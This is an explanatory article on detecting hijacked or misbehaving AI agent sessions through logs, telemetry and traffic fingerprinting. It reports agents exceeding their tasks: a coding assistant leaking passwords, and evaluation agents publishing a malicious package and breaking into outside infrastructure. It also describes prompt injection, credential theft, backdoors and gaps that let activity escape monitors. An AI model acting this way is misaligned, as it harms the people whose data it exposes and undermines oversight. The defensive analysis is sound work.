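# Detecting anomalous AI agent sessions that hold tool access

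## How an agent session goes wrong while its permissions stay valid

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and makes tool calls to carry out a task. A tool call is one request to an outside function or API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another), together with its arguments and the response. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, review code and move data between business systems. This work requires credentials, which are the keys, tokens or accounts that other systems accept as proof of who is calling. Credential checks stop callers who lack valid credentials, but they don't stop an agent that someone has hijacked, or that has gone off course by itself, if its credentials are valid and allow what it requests. Anomaly detection for agents means trying to find such cases from what the agent does.

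### What a session consists of

A session is everything an agent does from receiving a task until it finishes or someone stops it. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop inside a session with a formula. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*ₜ = (*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁), where each *a* is an action, usually a tool call, and each *o* is the response. The next action is *a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ, *G*, *T*), where *G* is the objective, *T* is the set of tools, and π is the agent's policy, in practice the language model with its instructions. The loop runs until the model picks a special "finish" action. Tool responses enter the history, so a sentence in an email or a web page can change what the agent does next. The formula doesn't include permissions, because the systems that receive the calls enforce them outside the loop.

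Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic. A host application runs the model and contains a client, which exchanges messages with a server that provides the tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, a fourfold rise within the year.

An MCP call is a short structured message. The sample that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with the 28 July version includes the method (a tool call), the tool ("search"), the argument ("otters") and the name of the calling program, but not the agent's task. The same version made the protocol stateless. Each request is now sent without the session identifier used in earlier versions, so anyone who wants to judge a whole session has to link its requests by other means. Some detectors need the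 whole session. The one in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) classifies a session only after its last tool call has finished, using tool names, arguments and responses but not the model's reasoning.

### Five cases in which the checks pass

A tool call normally has to pass two checks before it takes effect. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization decides whether the call is allowed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for authorization: the right person must have authorized this particular action, within the intended scope and in the current context. An ordinary permission check only compares the call with the scope of the credential, for instance "may read customer records", and allows the call if it fits. Each of the five cases below can pass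 the ordinary check while failing the demanding standard or doing damage that no permission rule describes.

The simplest case is a stolen credential. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* recounts an example described by METR, an AI research organisation. An attacker found an exposed agent dashboard, prompted the agent to reveal the API key for its model provider, and used the key for about three weeks, consuming model credits that METR valued at about $600,000. Authentication passed throughout because it tests only whether the caller has the key. The caller's network address is also an unreliable signal, because in another intrusion in the same article the attacker worked from inside the victim's cloud environment and could send requests from legitimate addresses. The 2025 theft of access tokens for Drift, Salesloft's chat agent,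 likewise gave outsiders credentials that other companies' systems accepted.

An attacker can sometimes start an agent without stealing anything. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) summarises a study by Arrakis Security, which found that about 76% of the enabled agents it examined had not run for 60 days, though their credentials still worked. Outsiders could start about a quarter of these dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts the agent without requiring proof of who sent the request. Arrakis is a security vendor, and its figures come from its own customers. Some of the agents run only monthly or quarterly, so an agent that has been idle for 60 days is not always abandoned.

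In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool response. An agent may have permission to read an inbox, for example, where strangers can leave text. In Liu and colleagues' notation, the attacker replaces the response *o*ₜ with a manipulated one, perhaps containing a line that tells the model to disregard its earlier commands, and the policy computes the next action from the altered history. The agent still logs in as itself and calls tools that its operator gave it. Surapani and colleagues class this as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority for someone who has none.

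*AGATE* (2026) proposes a stricter gate for tool calls. It separates the question of who authorized an action from the question of where the action's data came from, which a scope check treats as one. The gate ties each approval to one session and to the exact parameters of the call. Stricter authorization can leave fewer openings for injection, but only where someone has declared in advance what the agent may do. That is hard when the agent is useful because it handles requests nobody listed.

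A user can also direct the agent to do harm. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team, which attacks systems to test them, found several agents that held individual users' credentials and answered any authorized user on the internal network. A colleague could therefore use the agent to get data that their own account couldn't access. The user is allowed to talk to the agent and the agent is allowed to access the data, but neither check covers whether that user may see that data.

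TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* describes a milder case, drawing on observations by the security firm NordLayer. An employee whose MCP connection appeared to block some internal documentation asked the assistant whether a fresh API token would provide another way to reach it, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The employee may only have wanted convenience, but the calls would have been the same with a worse motive, which is part of what makes detection difficult.

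In the fourth case, an agent exceeds its task without an attacker or a malicious user. TechRadar also describes a quality assurance engineer who asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords. In 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the entire file and sent the contents to an external AI service. When it then worked in a fresh copy of the project without that file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. The assistant had permission to read all of this on the engineer's machine, so a permission check would not have blocked it.

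SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes a more damaging episode that also began with a missing item. An evaluation agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 found that its setup instructions named a software package that did not exist, and published a malicious package to the public Python registry. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the agent used credentials exposed on one of them to enter a security vendor's infrastructure. The article also covers the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's evaluation agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In both incidents, the agents left their assigned environments and used credentials that worked for anyone who held them.

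The last cause is plain malfunction. If a search tool keeps returning an error and the model keeps repeating the search without ever picking the "finish" action, the session becomes an endless loop. Each call repeats one that the system has already accepted, so every call is permitted unless someone has set a limit on volume. A malfunction can also be hard to notice. Liu and colleagues give the example of a medical triage tool that maps "cough" to the psychiatry department, after which the agent proceeds sensibly from a wrong premise.

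A session is compromised if an outsider steers it through stolen credentials or planted instructions, and misbehaving if the agent exceeds its task or malfunctions without an attacker. Neither term fits user-directed harm well, since the user is an insider and the agent follows instructions. These terms describe causes, but a detector can use only calls and responses. A long run of customer-record reads could come from a thief, a planted instruction, a careless agent or a manager with a good reason.

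### Anomaly detection and misuse detection

Computer security has two established ways of searching such records, misuse detection and anomaly detection, which Sundaram describes in *An Introduction to Intrusion Detection*. Misuse detection flags whatever matches the patterns of known attacks, as a virus scanner does, so it is of little use against new ones. Anomaly detection flags departures from a baseline, which is a statistical description of normal behaviour. For an agent, a misuse rule might flag any tool response that contains a command to ignore the model's instructions. An anomaly rule might flag a session that reads many more records than the agent usually reads.

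The case for anomaly detection rests on Dorothy Denning's 1987 argument that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves abnormal use of it, so abnormal use should reveal the exploitation. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, object that researchers adopted this argument without testing it and added its converse, that whatever is anomalous is malicious. The underlying problem, according to Sundaram, is that intrusive and anomalous activities overlap, but each category includes activities that the other does not.

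A session can therefore do harm without looking anomalous. An attacker who knows the agent's usual pace can keep to it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes another case, the dormant backdoor, a behaviour hidden in the model's weights that produces nothing unusual until a particular trigger appears. The survey also states that monitoring cannot distinguish the triggered behaviour from intended behaviour. That seems right if the triggered calls resemble ordinary work, but too strong if the trigger sets off a burst of strange calls. Repetition can also make harm look normal by accident. By the tenth session in which the coding assistant read the password file, doing so was its usual behaviour, and a baseline learned from those weeks would have counted the leak as normal.

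Harmless anomalies are even more common. A new tool, a new customer or a bad week changes what an agent does. Whether a change is harmful also depends on the organization. Gates and Taylor note that peer-to-peer file sharing may be a violation at a military site and ordinary traffic at a university. The same is true of an agent emailing customer data to an outside contractor. Elastic, a security software company, encountered this problem in intrusions where attackers ran commands through AI applications such as Claude Code. According to DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software*, blocking every unusual action by such an application could produce too many alerts, while trusting approved applications by default could let an attack through.

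It is unclear how much of Gates and Taylor's 2006 critique applies to agents. They were writing about network traffic, which varies enormously, and they allowed that Denning's assumption was perhaps correct for a single system in 1987. An agent with a few tools and one kind of task looks more like that single system, while a general-purpose coding agent looks more like the network.

### Measuring a detector

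In a lecture on intrusion detection, Herrmann (2015) sets out the four possible outcomes of any yes-or-no detector: a harmful session is flagged (true positive), a harmful session is missed (false negative), a harmless session is flagged (false positive) or a harmless session is left alone (true negative). The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless sessions that are flagged, is easy to confuse with precision, which is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful. If a day has 100 harmless sessions and one harmful one, and a detector flags the harmful session and four harmless ones, its false positive rate is 4% but its precision is only 20%, because four of the five flagged sessions are harmless.

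The unit used for a false alarm rate matters as much as the rate itself. Gates and Taylor could not establish whether one detector's reported false alarm rates of 4% and 14% referred to packets, sessions or something else. The same ambiguity arises when an agent makes several tool calls per session, since a 1% false alarm rate per call affects far more than 1% of sessions if the false alarms occur in different sessions.

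Many detectors give each session a score and let the operator choose the threshold for flagging one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises such a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random harmful session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With two harmful and four harmless sessions, there are eight harmful-harmless pairs, and a detector that orders seven of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.875. Because AUROC, unlike precision (the share of flagged sessions that are harmful), does not depend on how rare harmful sessions are, a detector with an excellent AUROC can still send its operators mostly false alarms.

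### An invented support agent

This example uses an invented support agent and invented numbers. The agent works under its own account and has four tools: search_tickets, read_customer, update_ticket and send_email. Its credential covers every customer record, and no rule limits whom it may email. In the table, the 95th percentile is the value that 95% of sessions stay at or below, and the standard deviation measures how far the daily count typically differs from its average.

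| Ordinary behaviour | Typical value | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per session | median 6 | 95th percentile 14 |
| Customer reads per session | median 1 | 95th percentile 3 |
| Sessions per day | 100 | – |
| Customer reads per day | 120 | standard deviation 15 |

In session A, an attacker has planted text in a support ticket. The agent reads the ticket, runs 1 search, reads customer records 12 times, and sends 1 email to an outside address.

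In Case B, a thief uses the agent's stolen credential rather than planted text, and runs 40 extra sessions in one day, each reading 3 customer records.

Session C is harmless. After an outage, a support lead asks the agent to make the same 12 customer reads as in session A, and the email goes to the lead.

Catching A, catching B and clearing C each take different evidence.

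## What is recorded in a session and whom the log names as the actor

Sessions A and C in the example each contain the same 12 customer reads and one email. A detector can tell them apart only if the record includes the email's recipient, the person who asked for the work, or the text the agent read beforehand. An operator has to set up the recording of each of these in advance.

### One tool call as a log entry

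OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, a start time, an end time and a set of fields. Each span except the first also holds the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. Spans linked in this way form a trace. In the example in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, which uses the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, the top span covers the whole agent run, and the spans below it cover each request to the model and each tool call. A long session can produce several traces, linked by a shared conversation identifier.

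The table shows the email from session A as such a record, with invented identifiers and times. The right-hand column follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Item | Value in session A | Place in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Session | conv-2041 | conversation ID, on the agent's span |
| Parent | span 01, the agent run | parent identifier of the span |
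| Agent | support-agent, version 3 | agent name, ID and version, on the agent's span |
| User | none; a ticket started the task | no field on the tool span |
| Credential | the agent's own account | no field on the tool span |
| Tool | send_email | tool name, recommended |
| Arguments | an outside address and the message text | opt-in, marked as sensitive |
| Response | "accepted for delivery" | opt-in, marked as sensitive |
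| Time | 10:42:07.1 to 10:42:07.5 | start and end of the span |
| Outcome | no error | error type, only if the call fails |

The outcome is "no error" because the mail system accepted the message. Error fields help find an agent that keeps repeating a failing search, but a theft can succeed without producing any errors. The tool span also has no standard field for the user or the credential, so an operator who wants to record them there has to add custom fields.

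The software records an "opt-in" item only if the operator turns it on. According to OpenTelemetry, the default telemetry includes metadata such as model names, token counts and durations, but omits prompts and tool arguments because they can contain sensitive data. Under those settings, sessions A and C each leave a record of 12 calls to read_customer and one to send_email, all without errors. The recipient's address distinguishes the two sessions, but it is a tool argument, so the default telemetry omits it.

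### The state of the conventions

The names of these fields are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, traces the changes from version 1.37 of the conventions to version 1.41, including the addition of MCP fields in 1.39. In June 2026 the project moved all of this material to a separate repository, to which OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now redirects readers. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to version 1.42.0 of the core conventions. Wang adds that the new repository still labels the material "Development" and had no official release by 21 August 2026. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* gives the same account. On that evidence, 1.41 was the last numbered version to develop the agent conventions.

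Renaming a log field can hide sessions from a detector. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions replaced gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name, but OpenTelemetry tells older recording software to keep sending the old format unless the operator opts in to the new one. A company with several agents can therefore receive both names, and a search for one misses every agent that uses the other.

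Coverage is also uneven. When OpenTelemetry compared coding assistants, Copilot exported full traces, OpenAI's Codex exported log events and metrics, and Claude Code had trace support only in beta. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that Anthropic added trace export to its Claude Platform in October 2026, also as a public beta. Each additional agent framework (the software that runs the loop of model and tools) needs its own recording code. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says this code takes substantial engineering time for each framework, and describes a trial in which agents write it and engineers review it.

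### Four places to observe a call

A company can record a tool call in the agent framework, at a tool gateway, at the identity provider or in the service that receives the call. A tool gateway is a server that relays calls between agents and tools. An identity provider verifies accounts and issues access tokens.

| Observation point | What it can record | What it cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | the task, model requests, tool calls and their order | use of the agent's credential by other programs |
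| Tool gateway | calls that pass through it | local tools, local planning, calls that bypass it |
| Identity provider | logins and the issue of tokens | what the holder does with a token afterwards |
| Service called | each request and the account behind it | the task, the text that prompted the call, calls to other services |

The framework can record the most about session A, because it handles both the ticket text and the calls that followed. Wang, who writes for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, similarly says, against his company's interest, that a gateway alone does not give a complete agent trace, because some of the agent's work never passes through it.

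In Case B, if the thief uses the stolen credential from a separate program, the company's agent framework records none of the 40 sessions. The gateway records them only if the thief's calls go through it. The identity provider may also have no record of them if the thief holds a still-valid token that it issued earlier. The customer database still receives all 120 extra reads.

Combining these records requires an identifier that travels with the call. OpenTelemetry has a field for an MCP session identifier, but the stateless July 2026 version of the protocol no longer sends one. Trace context can partly replace it. In the package documented by pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), the MCP request carries the caller's trace identifier in a metadata field, so that client and server spans join one trace. This helps when the caller is honest, but a thief can omit or invent the identifier because the caller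 supplies it.

### Whose name is in the log

In conventional software, a person logs in and the log names that person as the one who made each change. With delegated access, an agent acts on a person's behalf using that person's permissions, so the log names the person even though the agent acted. Suppose the support agent had no account of its own and used the support lead's permissions. In session A, the database might then log 12 customer reads by the support lead. An investigator would start by questioning the lead, who knew nothing of the planted text. A baseline for the lead's account would also mix the lead's habits with the agent's.

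NVIDIA's red team found agents that answered any authorized colleague. A service that logs only the account would record the credential's owner, but not the agent or the colleague who made the request.

A separate agent identity, meaning an account that belongs to the agent, prevents confusion between the agent and an employee. The support agent in the example has one, so the database logs its reads under its own name. But the database then doesn't record the support lead who requested session C. An access token with a delegation field can identify both the person whose authority the agent is using and the agent that is acting. The OAuth 2.0 token exchange standard uses the "act" (actor) field for the agent. The service still has to write both names to its log.

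Tool calls are harder to trace to a person when the request passes through a longer chain. Surapani and colleagues describe five layers: the human user, the company that operates the agent, a main agent that plans the work, the sub-agents it starts, and the tool. Each layer can present a valid identity to the next even when the link to the person's request has been lost. They use the term "attribution gap" for the resulting class of calls, which authenticate correctly but which nobody can trace to a task a person authorized.

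As evidence that the gap is common, they cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which 28% of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all environments. They argue that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this accountability. That inference is too strong, because an organization that can trace its agents in nine out of ten environments would also fall outside the 28%.

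A system can keep the chain by recording every handover. The World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard, PROV-DM, has a relation called actedOnBehalfOf, which can link a sub-agent to the main agent and the main agent to a person. The Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which Surapani and colleagues also describe, adds a cryptographic signature at each handover. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can then check the chain offline. But every participant has to sign, and a company cannot always enforce this when its agents work across different systems.

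Even a complete chain shows only whose authority a call used. In session A, it would correctly show the support agent reading records under its own account while handling a ticket. The attacker wouldn't appear because they never held an identity in the chain. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep a second graph, which tracks where content came from and where it can flow. An investigator needs the text of the ticket to reconstruct the attacker's role.

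### What content analysis requires

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, a service that looks for harmful or malfunctioning agent sessions, gives an idea of how much has to be in place before anyone can analyse such text. It was in private preview when Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* reported on it. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, an agent qualifies only if it meets all of the following conditions:

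- It runs on Google's Agent Runtime and uses version 1.2 or later of the company's Agent Development Kit for Python.
- OpenTelemetry tracing and logging are on, and the raw telemetry includes the content of prompts and responses.
- The storage areas for logs and traces are in the same US multi-region, with Google's analysis features enabled for the log storage.
- The service's scanner accounts have permission to read that storage.
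- The agent is already sending data.

The second condition reverses OpenTelemetry's default of leaving content out. The fourth creates another set of accounts that can read everything the agent reads, so an attacker who took over one of them would not need to hijack the agent. The US requirement also rules out the service, for now, for companies that must keep customer data in Europe.

Google Cloud writes that the service evaluates agents' "live reasoning traces", but the listed conditions call for prompts, responses and execution records. Wang points out that the OpenTelemetry conventions do not expose a model's private reasoning. Presumably the service can examine reasoning only where the model has written it into its output. It would still have access to an instruction planted in a ticket, because the ticket enters the model's prompt.

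### The privacy cost and its remedies

A log with full content contains a copy of whatever the agent reads. The support agent makes about 120 customer reads a day, so after 30 days its log would hold roughly 3,600 copies of customer records, open to anyone with access to the log. If the coding assistant that read a password file in 10 sessions had been running with full capture, its log would also have contained the passwords, and someone could have stolen them from there.

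OpenTelemetry gives operators three choices for recording content. By default, they record none. They can store it in the spans, which suits test environments and others where volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it. They can also store it separately and put only a reference in the span. The project recommends this last option for production systems with sensitive data or high volumes, because operators can then set different access rules for the content. For example, a support engineer could look up how long a call took without being able to open the customer's record.

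Snowflake, a data platform company, automatically redacts sensitive data from a session and replaces identities with aliases that hold only within that session before its detector's model receives it. Authorized reviewers can still access the real identities. A final scan looks for sensitive data that the earlier steps missed. If it finds any, the whole session fails and the model receives nothing.

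If the software replaces every email address with the word "address", sessions A and C become indistinguishable again. An alias such as "outside recipient 1" would hide the address but still show that the recipient is outside, which a detector needs to know. Aliases that last for only one session would show whether the agent in session A looked up 12 different customers or one customer 12 times, but they would hide whether the 40 sessions in case B covered 120 customers or the same three repeatedly.

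Retention limits involve a similar trade-off. Deleting content after two weeks instead of 30 days would cut the support agent's store of copied records by about half. But the coding assistant leaked passwords over three weeks, so an investigator who arrived at the end would find the content of the first sessions gone. Surapani and colleagues stress that reconstruction requires all the intermediate logs to remain searchable for the whole period under investigation. A sensible compromise is to delete content early and keep metadata for longer, though a late investigation may then establish that the agent sent an email but not what it said.

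### How missing logs become missed sessions

A detector's test results usually describe the sessions it received, but its performance in use also depends on how many sessions reach it. If a share *p* of harmful sessions is recorded and the detector flags a share *d* of those, it catches *p* × *d* of all harmful sessions. Many systems keep only a sample of traces to save storage. With 10% random sampling, a detector that flags 90% of the harmful sessions it receives catches 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, of all harmful sessions.

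If all 40 sessions in case B passed through the same sampler, the chance of losing every one would be only 0.9⁴⁰, about 1.5%. On average, the sampler would keep four sessions, each with three customer reads, which would not look unusual.

Google Cloud gives customers a list of agents they can choose to analyse, but it omits agents that don't meet its conditions, so an administrator who relies on the list may not learn that those agents exist. Agents that qualify appear as "monitored agents" even though the service analyses none of their logs until someone enables them, which could easily mislead an administrator.

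Logs can also miss parts of a session. Message content can exceed the storage system's size limits, and OpenTelemetry permits recording software to shorten it, which might cut a planted instruction at the end of a long email. Software that converts logs for a detector can also fail on unusual input. If it treats the failure as an empty session, the detector finds nothing wrong. Snowflake guards against this by keeping dropped inputs, empty responses and conversion errors visible as failures. Its system queues work that it can retry and leaves the rest as exceptions for someone to resolve. This works only if people review the exceptions, since an attacker might cause failures on purpose.

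Altered records are harder to notice than missing ones. An attacker who controls the machine running the agent may be able to switch off the framework's logging or rewrite its log files. A record can also be false without being altered. Surapani and colleagues warn that an inaccurate or malicious tool description can make the audit trail misrepresent what happened. If a tool is described as formatting tickets but also sends them to another server, the framework logs only a formatting call.

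Sending log entries immediately to append-only storage, where programs can add entries but not change them, protects the entries that have arrived. It doesn't correct entries that were false from the start or supply entries that never arrived. To find these problems, an operator can compare records from different observation points. On an average day with case B under way, the customer database would log about 240 reads under the agent's account. If the thief works from a separate program, the agent framework would log only about 120. Incomplete logging in the framework could produce the same difference, so someone would have to rule that out before treating the credential as stolen.

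## How agent traffic differs from human traffic

In case B, the stolen credential is valid, but the thief's program may connect differently from the agent's software, and a thief working by hand would click and pause differently. How useful these differences are depends on who is monitoring the traffic. A website open to strangers has to work out what kind of visitor each one is, while an organization monitoring its own accounts should already know which credentials belong to agents and can check whether each is still used the way its agent normally uses it.

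Most of the measurements come from websites. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify visitors from the technical details of a single request. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adds timing and behaviour on the page. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) compares people with agents and with bots (here, programs that follow fixed rules without a language model). *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the visitor is an agent and tries to identify the model behind it.

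In the table, accuracy is the share of visits a classifier labels correctly. F1 combines a label's precision with the share of its true cases that the classifier finds, and macro-F1 is the average F1 over all labels.

| Study | Visitors | Labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 web agents, 3 browser automation tools, 3 simple scrapers and the researchers themselves; 1,383 visits | each tool, and humans; scrapers left out | 99.3% accuracy |
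| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents and 3 conventional crawlers, 30 runs each; 30 people | each agent, and humans; crawlers left out of the combined test | 100% accuracy |
| Xu and Li | 12 people, 6 bot setups and 3 agent setups; 720 visits | human, bot or agent | 95.8% accuracy, averaged over four classifiers |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models, each given 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon | each model | 73–79% macro-F1, depending on the task |

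### Declared identity and signed requests

The simplest evidence is the name a visitor gives. A web request can carry a User-Agent header, which is text naming the browser or program. A site can also publish a robots.txt file that asks certain programs to stay away. Both depend on the visitor's cooperation. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, all six agents got past a robots.txt file and a filter that checked declared names.

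Web Bot Auth makes a declared name harder to fake. An agent's operator registers a public key, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. The receiving service checks each signature against the registered key. According to Xu and Li, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, supports the method and runs programmes that recognise signed agents and verified bots.

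Only some agents appear to sign their requests. Fayolle and colleagues ran six agents in January and February 2026, and they mention signature headers only for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Despite its signature headers, ChatGPT Agent got stuck on Turnstile, Cloudflare's automatic browser check, probably because of something in its headers. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on the researchers' own computers, passed every defence they tried, as did Anthropic's Claude for Chrome with one of its two models.

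A valid signature shows that someone holding the operator's key sent the request, but it doesn't identify the task or the person behind the request. Xu and Li add that an ordinary script can use the same key, so the signature doesn't show that a language model took part. A missing signature is even weaker evidence, because people's browsers don't sign requests and neither do many agents.

Xu and Li built a reversed CAPTCHA to test directly whether a client is using a language model. The client must answer a question about a report of about 600 to 1,100 words, which the service generates by filling a template with random facts. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens, while two simple scripts managed 21% and 4%. However, a client could use a model to pass the challenge once and a script for everything afterwards, and a malicious agent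 would also pass.

### Network addresses, TLS and headers

A site has the visitor's network address before any page loads. Agents that run in the cloud may connect from known data centres, whereas an agent on someone's own computer shares that person's address. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, a reputation service classed 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses as data-centre addresses. The figure was 1–2% for two other cloud agents, Skyvern and the hosted version of BrowserUse, because their providers route visits through home internet connections. The classifier labelled 59.6% of visits correctly from addresses alone.

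Agent traffic can also differ from human traffic in TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts web connections. A program opens a TLS connection with an unencrypted message that lists the encryption methods and extensions it supports. The list depends on the software, and a tool called JA4 condenses it into a short code. ChatGPT Agent had a code that no other tool in the experiment shared, so TLS alone identified it perfectly. Agents that drove an ordinary Chrome browser on the researchers' computers mostly had the same codes as a person using Chrome. Overall accuracy was 45.4% with TLS alone and 80.6% with TLS and the network address combined.

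Xu and Li also found that bots and agents using the same browser tools had identical TLS fingerprints, and that ordinary Chrome matched several of them. Kang and colleagues could sort their six agents into two groups by the order in which the agents offered TLS encryption methods, but they suspect that this order depends on the computer hosting the agent. If so, a provider that moved its agent to different machines might change the fingerprint without changing the agent.

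HTTP headers, the descriptive lines sent with each request, can reveal an agent when they contradict one another. In Kang and colleagues' data, the headers describing a request's purpose appeared in combinations that a real browser would not produce in 89% of Browser Use's requests. Four other agents identified their browser as headless Chrome, which runs without a visible window, in 93–100% of requests. Skyvern's headers were the closest to a human visitor's.

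Kang and colleagues also report that the order of the headers changed on almost every page load, and suggest that agents rearrange them to suit the task. That seems doubtful, because the browser software, not the model, normally assembles the headers. The result for humans doesn't depend on this explanation, since the F1 for recognising humans from headers fell only from 0.952 to 0.938 when the researchers removed header order and other features that might reveal the source computer.

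### Browser properties

Once a page loads, its code can read properties such as screen size, permissions and the number of processor cores. Fayolle and colleagues found this layer the strongest, with 93.1% accuracy on its own and 99.3% when combined with addresses and TLS. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels, which no other tool did, and Skyvern always reported 32 cores. Modes that vendors advertise as stealthy often made agents easier to detect because they introduced inconsistencies.

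The human traffic in that comparison came only from the researchers visiting their own sites on two Linux computers. The agents that ran locally used the same machines and reported the same eight cores. The classifier therefore learned to separate a small set of known configurations, so its 99.3% accuracy doesn't show how accurate it would be on a public website, where visitors use thousands of different phones and laptops. The random split also put visits by the same tools in both the training and test data.

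*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) is less optimistic about browser properties. It compared seven agents with people on flight booking, shopping and forum tasks, and found that these properties separate agents poorly when several agents share them. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement worked better. The paper's classifier detected all seven agents while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one, but the classifier had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same kinds of agents.

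An API that agents call directly has no page on which to run such code. It can record addresses, TLS, headers and timing, but not mouse or keyboard activity. The support agent would normally call its four tools this way, so the best results from web pages may not apply to them.

### Timing, mouse and typing

People often expect software to be faster than a person. The shopping visits that Xu and Li recorded were more complicated:

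| Median per visit | People | Bots | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 14 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Time from first to last request | 39.4 s | 4.4 s | 43.6 s |
| Gap between requests | 0.59 s | 0.40 s | 3.22 s |

The bots moved through the shop quickly. The agents took about as long as the people, but with much longer gaps between requests, presumably because each step had to wait for the model. Xu and Li consider timing unreliable as a test on its own, because operators can easily change a program's pace.

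Timing also did badly at recognising people in the experiment by Kang and colleagues. It identified 85.7% of complete visits correctly across all groups, but its F1 for humans was 0.542, the lowest of any group. Mouse and keyboard behaviour identified every agent and every person correctly. Skyvern filled in text fields without pressing any keys. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which work from screenshots, typed character by character and moved the pointer from one click to the next. These three had nearly identical network fingerprints but could be told apart by their behaviour.

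The perfect score needs qualification. The test site had seven pages, and the classifier's features included which pages a visitor had opened. Four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, so the classifier could have relied on a quirk of this site. To protect their privacy, all 30 participants used the same laptop, which belonged to the researchers, so the human network data came from one computer. The conventional crawlers don't run page code, so they produced no behavioural data. Kang and colleagues left them out of the combined test, although their conclusion claims 100% accuracy for agents, crawlers and humans together.

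Xu and Li's test is harder because participants used their own devices and the researchers tested each classifier on people and a shopping task absent from its training data. All four classifiers labelled every human visit correctly, and the only errors were between bots and agents. The best classifier labelled all 600 test visits correctly, while the two weakest each labelled nearly 50 bot visits as agents.

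But the test included only 24 human visits, from four people. Even if the visits were independent, a classifier that misjudged 12% of human visits would still get all 24 right about one time in twenty. Someone who navigates by keyboard or with a screen reader might move the mouse as little as an agent does, and a busy site would have many such visitors. The study is too small to measure how often the classifier would mistake them for software.

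Waiting for better evidence also gives a visitor time to read more pages. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, macro-F1 passed 60% after three requests, mostly because of headers and TLS. Behaviour became useful later, after a visitor had read several pages.

### New agents and other websites

None of the three experiments in the table that include people left an entire agent out of training to test whether the classifier would recognise it as an agent, so their scores apply to known agents. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may get worse as agents change, and Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change during four months of observation.

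Lugoloobi and colleagues tested more changes of condition, but they were trying to identify which model was behind a session. They recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and their timing, and reduced each session to 41 features. Their best-known result, an F1 of 96%, is for one model on one set of questions. Across all 14 models, macro-F1 was 73–79% when training and test sessions came from the same kind of task, compared with about 7% for guessing.

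Classifiers did much worse on tasks and sites they weren't trained on. When trained on one Wikipedia or Amazon task and tested on another task at the same site, they scored 41–56%. When trained on one site and tested on the other, their macro-F1 fell to 26–30%. Changing the software around the model (the harness, or agent framework) lowered scores even more. In a smaller test with six models, classifiers scored 80–83% when trained and tested on the same harness, but 10–21% when tested on the other, where guessing would give about 17%. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to 74–81%.

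These results suggest that a site could keep a classifier working by collecting fresh examples from its own pages, and retraining took only seconds. The site would still need labelled sessions from each new agent. Detecting that a session came from a model absent from training was much harder. The AUROC exceeded 0.60 for most models, but for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite it fell to 0.38 on one task, worse than guessing. Seed-2.0-Lite was among the easiest models to identify once the classifier had been trained on it.

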